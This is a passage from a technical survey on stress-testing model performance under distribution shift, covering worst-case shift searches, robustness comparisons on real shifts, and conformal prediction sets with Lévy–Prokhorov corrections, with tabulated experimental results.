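Reweighting can estimate the loss for any one value of $\delta$, but searching over many values tends to select a shift whose estimate is high by chance. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic:

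$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell]+g\,\delta+\tfrac12H\delta^2.$$

When a yes-or-no decision shifts equally in all groups, the slope $g$ is the average within-group covariance between the loss and the decision. The curvature $H$ is also an average over the original data, so the search doesn't need weights. With many shifts at once, $\delta$ becomes a vector, and efficient algorithms can still find the quadratic's maximum.

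They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from artificial face images, using 31 parameters to represent changes in attributes such as baldness and glasses. They could check each prediction because they could generate new images for any shift. The classifier's original accuracy was 0.912. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

| Search method | Predicted accuracy after the shift | Actual accuracy | Time |
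|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.01 seconds |
| Reweighting | 0.821 | 0.889 | 2.14 seconds |

The quadratic found a more harmful shift than reweighting did in 96% of simulations. When reweighting only had to evaluate the quadratic's shift, it also predicted 0.863, so most of its error came from the search. One typical shift lowered the share of bald people from 62% to 46% among older men and from 38% to 21% among young men, and raised it from 5% to 11% among older women. This shift was more harmful than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The quadratic isn't an upper bound, and it becomes less reliable as shifts get larger. The method also doesn't cover changes in the images themselves, such as those caused by a different camera, if the attributes stay the same.

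### Moving and reweighting together

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* lets each test case change both its input and its weight. Moving a case from $x$ to $z$ and giving it weight $w$ costs

$$\theta_1\,w\,\|z-x\|^2+\theta_2\,(w\ln w-w+1),$$

while changing its label has infinite cost. The evaluator sets an unacceptable loss and looks for the lowest average cost that reaches it. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, no case can move and the cost is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, the weights stay at 1 and the cost is a squared order-2 Wasserstein distance that keeps labels fixed.

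In one example, the test inputs are 2, 5, 8 and 9, the model fails on inputs of 9.5 or more, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ both equal 1. The lowest-cost way to reach a failure rate of 50% is to move the case at 9 to 9.5 and double its weight, at a cost of 0.27. Without reweighting, the case at 8 would also have to move to 9.5, and the cost would be 0.63. Reweighting alone could not reach 50%, because the model doesn't fail on any recorded input.

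In tests on Californian census data, the results depended on which kind of shift was penalized less. A network trained on deliberately altered inputs was more stable when the test could change the inputs of cases, while one trained to emphasize high-loss cases was more stable when the test reweighted cases. The study also changed one input at a time. Both models of income were most or second most sensitive to an indicator for American Indians. In one of them, accuracy was 72% for the worst-performing racial group, compared with 82% overall. Retraining that model on changes to this indicator alone helped the group more than retraining it on changes to all racial indicators.

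The assumption that labels stay the same is doubtful here, because the method changes a person's recorded race but not their income. It also treats inputs as continuous, so a yes-or-no indicator can take a value such as 0.4. The sensitivity scores helped find a weak point, but the study checked them on more people from the same state, not on a shifted population.

### Comparing worst-case estimates with real shifts

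Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their estimate of worst-case accuracy with the sepsis model's accuracy at a second hospital. Their data came from 278,947 emergency visits to the first hospital, and they evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients. The testing rate was 11% at the first hospital and 23% at the second. The worst subsample's testing rate rose as the subsample shrank, reaching 23% when it contained 39% of the data. At that size, the estimated worst-case accuracy was about equal to the model's accuracy at the second hospital.

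This is encouraging, but the 39% was chosen using the second hospital's testing rate. The hospitals also belonged to the same network and had similar patients. Accuracy is a weak measure here too, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

The estimate's confidence interval is also in dispute. Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind it is wrong because it mishandles errors in the estimated cut-off $\eta$. They may be right about the proof, but the formula for $W_\alpha$ is flat in $\eta$ at the correct cut-off, so small errors in $\eta$ should have little effect on the estimate.

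Li and colleagues used 11,483 satellite images from 2003–2013 to estimate worst-case losses for four models that identify land use, and then compared the models on 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

| Model | Average loss, 2003–2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Loss on African images, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
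| DenseNet, trained for stability across groups | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The DenseNet trained for stability had the lowest average loss on the older images, but the CLIP-based model had the lowest worst-case loss and performed best on the later images. With only four models, this could partly be luck, and earlier research had already suggested that CLIP was robust. The worst-case losses could also rank the models correctly without being close to the later losses.

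*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied provenance shift, in which the relation between labels and the sources of the data changes. A model's accuracy on its worst predefined group in the original data did not reliably predict its worst-group accuracy after the shift, and improving the first did not necessarily improve the second. The size of the shift was a much better predictor.

The worst-case shift for one loss may also not be the worst for the decision a model supports. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) describes an emergency department with a scarce treatment. Some patients have unpredictable outcomes but almost never need the treatment. A search for the lowest accuracy would fill the department with these patients, although deciding whom to treat would then be easy. Patients with more predictable outcomes but very different needs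 could lead to worse decisions. On real data, the worst-case shifts for different measures often differed substantially.

If the evaluator has unlabelled inputs from the deployment site, they can drop the assumption that labels depend on inputs in the same way there as in the original data. A method by Rosenfeld and Garg trains a second classifier to agree with the fixed model on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. The disagreement gives an upper bound on the new error rate, apart from sampling error, if the true labels don't differ from the model's predictions by more than the second classifier does. *ODD* (2025) limits disagreement where the old and new inputs overlap. In its tests, this brought the predicted performance closer to the true performance without making the bound less reliable.

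A worst-case risk can also be a valid bound but predict the actual loss poorly. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* points out that real shifts often don't follow the worst direction in a Wasserstein ball, so the actual loss may be well below the bound. None of these studies compared quantile, moment and Wasserstein sets on the same model and the same real shift, so they don't show which kind would have come closest to the actual loss.

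## Prediction sets whose coverage must survive a shift

Some models give a set of possible answers instead of a single one, such as a range of delivery times or a list of likely diagnoses. The evaluator then wants to know the set's coverage, which is how often it contains the true answer. Conformal prediction builds such sets around a fixed model and bases their size on a quantile of the model's past errors. If a shift makes large errors more common, the sets have to grow to keep the same coverage.

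### A threshold from past errors

The method needs a score that measures how badly an answer fits a case. For a numerical answer, the score can be its distance from the model's prediction, and for a class, it can be 1 minus the probability the model gives that class. The evaluator scores the true answer for each case in a calibration sample kept out of training, then chooses one of these scores as a threshold. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

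If the new case is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, so it is no larger than the $j$-th smallest calibration score with probability at least $j/(n+1)$. Suppose a model's last ten delivery-time predictions were off by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 15 minutes. For 80% coverage, the evaluator needs the ninth smallest error, because $9/11$ is 82% and $8/11$ is 73%. The prediction set is the predicted time plus or minus 11 minutes.

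This guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but not if new cases come from a different distribution. Cauchois and colleagues tested it on nine regression datasets by giving more weight to test cases that lay further along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Intervals designed to cover 95% of true values often covered fewer, sometimes far fewer, even when the shift was small.

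For a fixed threshold, the miss rate is the expected value of a loss that equals 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The event in the running example has the same kind of loss. An evaluator can therefore put an ambiguity set around the distribution of scores and set the threshold to the highest quantile that the ambiguity set allows.

### A higher level or an added value

Suppose the scores are uniform from 0 to 10, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 9. A level band of 0.05 raises the threshold to the 95% quantile, while a value band of 0.5 instead adds 0.5 to the threshold. Either band gives 9.5 here, but where scores are sparse, the level band raises the threshold much further than the value band does.

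Divergence balls also call for a change in level. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of divergences, the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile at a higher level, and that this level doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. For example, if the chi-squared divergence (the average squared relative change in probability) can be as high as 0.05, keeping 90% coverage requires roughly the 95% quantile.

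Moment sets and Wasserstein balls of finite order work less well here. A distribution can have the same mean and variance as the uniform scores and a 90% quantile of 10, and an order-1 ball of radius 0.2 also contains a distribution with that quantile. With either ambiguity set, the threshold would have to be 10, so the prediction set would contain every possible answer.

### Lévy–Prokhorov sets

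Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for both kinds of change at once. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution that one can reach from the nominal one by moving at most a share $\eta$ of cases further than $\delta$:

$$\inf_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb{P}(|X-Z|>\delta)\ \le\ \eta.$$

They show that this amounts to moving every case by up to $\delta$ and then moving a share of up to $\eta$ anywhere. The set is the infinite-order Wasserstein ball when $\eta$ is zero and a total variation ball when $\delta$ is zero.

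For scores with nominal quantile function $Q_0$ and distribution function $F_0$, the highest possible quantile and the lowest possible coverage are

$$\sup_P Q_P(a)=Q_0(a+\eta)+\delta,\qquad \inf_P F_P(t)=F_0(t-\delta)-\eta,$$

provided that $a+\eta$ is below 1 and the coverage doesn't come out negative. The coverage formula holds because a score that started at or below $t-\delta$ is still at or below $t$ unless it belongs to the share $\eta$ that moved further. The bound is tight because every score can rise by $\delta$, after which a share $\eta$ just below the threshold can move just above it.

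With $\delta=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$, the set's worst-case risks for the three losses of the running example are 5.68 for the input itself, 0.12 for the event and 0.34 for the excess over 8. The infinite-order ball of radius 0.2 gives 5.20, 0.07 and 0.24.

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that, for a calibration sample of $n$ scores, the $j$-th smallest score plus $\delta$ has coverage of at least $j/(n+1)-\eta$ after the shift. The next table applies this bound to the ten delivery errors, with a coverage target of 80%.

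| Allowed shift | Score used | Threshold in minutes | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ninth, 11 | 11 | 82% |
| Every error may change by 1 minute | Ninth, 11 | 12 | 82% |
| A tenth of errors may change by any amount | Tenth, 15 | 15 | 81% |
| Both | Tenth, 15 | 16 | 81% |

If the largest error had been 40 minutes instead of 15, allowing for the change in level would have raised the threshold to 40, while the change in value would still have added one minute. With only ten scores, even the largest falls short of 80% coverage if $\eta$ exceeds about 0.109, so there is no finite threshold. The simpler correction that Aolaritei and colleagues use in their experiments is already too cautious for this example because it requires a quantile at the 109% level.

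An evaluator usually knows more about how inputs may change than about how scores may change. If the score has Lipschitz constant $k$, moving an input by $\delta$ changes its score by at most $k\delta$, while the share $\eta$ stays the same. This reduces a shift in thousands of pixels to a shift in one number. But in tests with noisy images and some wrong labels, Aolaritei and colleagues found the estimated Lipschitz constant too large to be useful. They used $k=2$ instead, which kept coverage above 90% in their tests but doesn't guarantee it.

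They also tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras, using photographs from new locations as the shifted data. The smallest sets that reached 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. They found these sets by comparing many pairs of $\delta$ and $\eta$ on the shifted photographs, which an evaluator can't do before deployment.

### A comparison on corrupted images

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting the threshold. Its target is at least 90% coverage with at least 90% of calibration samples. This is stricter than 90% coverage on average, which still allows an unlucky calibration sample to give a threshold that is too low. On ordinary images without shift, standard conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage but reached 90% with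 only 54.7% of calibration samples.

This requires an extra margin for sampling error, which can also be a change in level or in value. With 1,000 calibration cases, Long and colleagues' basic level margin is 3.4 percentage points and requires no assumption about the distribution of scores. The level margin needs at least 135 cases to give a finite threshold, while a value margin gives one for any sample size. But a guaranteed value margin depends on the lowest density of the scores across their range, which evaluators rarely know. Long and colleagues therefore chose a margin of 0.02 for the corrupted images.

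The model was a ResNet-152 network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. In each of 200 trials, Long and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 1,000 clean images from the ImageNet validation set and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. The corruptions were Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, taken from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that alters these images at five levels of severity. The score was 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true class.

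To allow for the shift, the infinite-order methods added 0.008 to the threshold. The Lévy–Prokhorov methods added 0.002 and raised the level by 2 percentage points. The table gives the results for the mildest motion blur.

| Correction for the shift | Margin for sampling error | Average coverage | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Trials in which every set held all 1,000 classes |
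|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard conformal prediction) | Average guarantee only | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Infinite-order | Level | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Infinite-order | Value | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Average guarantee only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Level | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Value | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

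Standard conformal prediction failed even at this severity, and under Gaussian noise its average coverage fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5. The Lévy–Prokhorov method with an average guarantee met its guarantee, but its coverage was below 90% for about a quarter of calibration samples. The version with a level margin met the stricter target for all three corruptions at severities 1 and 2, then fell short as severity increased. The version with a value margin deteriorated most slowly and still reached 90% coverage with about 40% of samples at severity 5, but it did so by often including all 1,000 classes in its prediction sets.

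Adding a fixed amount to the threshold is risky here because scores can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 includes every class. If the threshold is already 0.98, adding 0.022 makes the prediction set useless. Raising the level only selects a higher recorded score, which is normally still below 1. When Long and colleagues varied the budget at severity 2, the sets grew steeply with the added value and much more slowly with the level. For fog, the smallest budget they tried was enough.

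Long and colleagues conclude that the Lévy–Prokhorov method with a level margin offers the best compromise. The case for it is weaker than they suggest, because the infinite-order method with a level margin also reached 90% coverage with every sample and had a smaller median set, although it included every class in 3% of trials. The budgets also differed. They chose the Lévy–Prokhorov budget so that the version with an average guarantee would reach 90% at severity 1, and gave the infinite-order methods a larger value correction because those methods have no level correction. The results therefore depend on these choices as well as on the type of set.

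### A different order on driving data

The ranking changed when the score had no upper limit. Long and colleagues used recordings from the nuScenes driving dataset and predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction. The score was the distance between the predicted and actual positions, so the prediction set was a circle. They calibrated its radius on 1,000 vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning vehicles, repeating this 1,000 times. The infinite-order methods allowed for a shift of 8 metres, and the Lévy–Prokhorov methods for 5 metres and 5 percentage points.

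| Correction for the shift | Margin for sampling error | Average coverage | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Average radius in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard conformal prediction) | Average guarantee only | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 |
| Infinite-order | Level | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 |
| Infinite-order | Value | 92.3% | 99.1% | 31.5 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Average guarantee only | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 |
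| Lévy–Prokhorov | Level | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Value | 94.1% | 99.9% | 33.1 |

With the Lévy–Prokhorov correction, the value margin now gave smaller sets than the level margin, and no method produced a useless set, because a circle can always grow. The division of the budget between level and value also mattered little, since every division that achieved 90% coverage on average gave a radius of 30 to 31 metres.

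The infinite-order methods succeeded here even though their assumption that the shift was at most 8 metres was false. Turning raised the 90% quantile of the error from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, so the actual shift was at least 9.5 metres. The margin for sampling error happened to make up the difference. A shift that sounds large may not affect the score. For example, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors, with 90% quantiles of 23.9 and 23.7 metres.

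These experiments can help an evaluator choose how to correct a threshold once the size of the shift is known, but they don't rank ambiguity sets for every evaluation. Each case has only one score, so dependence between inputs has no effect, and the loss depends only on whether the score exceeds a threshold, not on how far. The experiments also don't include moment sets or finite-order Wasserstein balls, and other budgets could have changed how the methods ranked.

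### Planning a path around moving obstacles

A prediction set can also determine what a system does next. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The planner predicts where the obstacles will go, draws a region around each predicted position and looks for a path that avoids these regions. The score is the largest scaled prediction error over all times and both obstacles, so a single threshold covers the whole journey.

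Rahaman and colleagues created ten test environments in which the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the original data and headed for different points across the corridor. They trained a generative model on five of these environments to produce artificial scores that match the obstacles' observed sideways speed. They then compared four thresholds, all with a target of 90% coverage:

- a threshold from the original data alone
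- a threshold from the artificial scores, with no margin for remaining differences
- the same threshold plus an infinite-order Wasserstein margin estimated from test data
- the same threshold plus a margin calculated from a bound on the generative model's error

When the planner fixed its path at the start, the two thresholds without a margin led to collisions, especially the one based on the original data. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even where coverage was poor. With either margin, the regions reached 90% coverage in all ten environments and almost no collisions occurred. Safety could exceed coverage because an obstacle outside its predicted region doesn't necessarily hit the vehicle, and collisions occurred only when obstacles strayed far outside.

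The paper also gives the Lévy–Prokhorov formula, but its experiments add only a value margin, so they don't test whether changing the level would have helped. The calculated margin comes from a bound on the order-2 Wasserstein distance, and such a bound does not by itself limit the infinite-order distance. The margin's success in ten similar simulations is therefore encouraging, but doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in a new environment.
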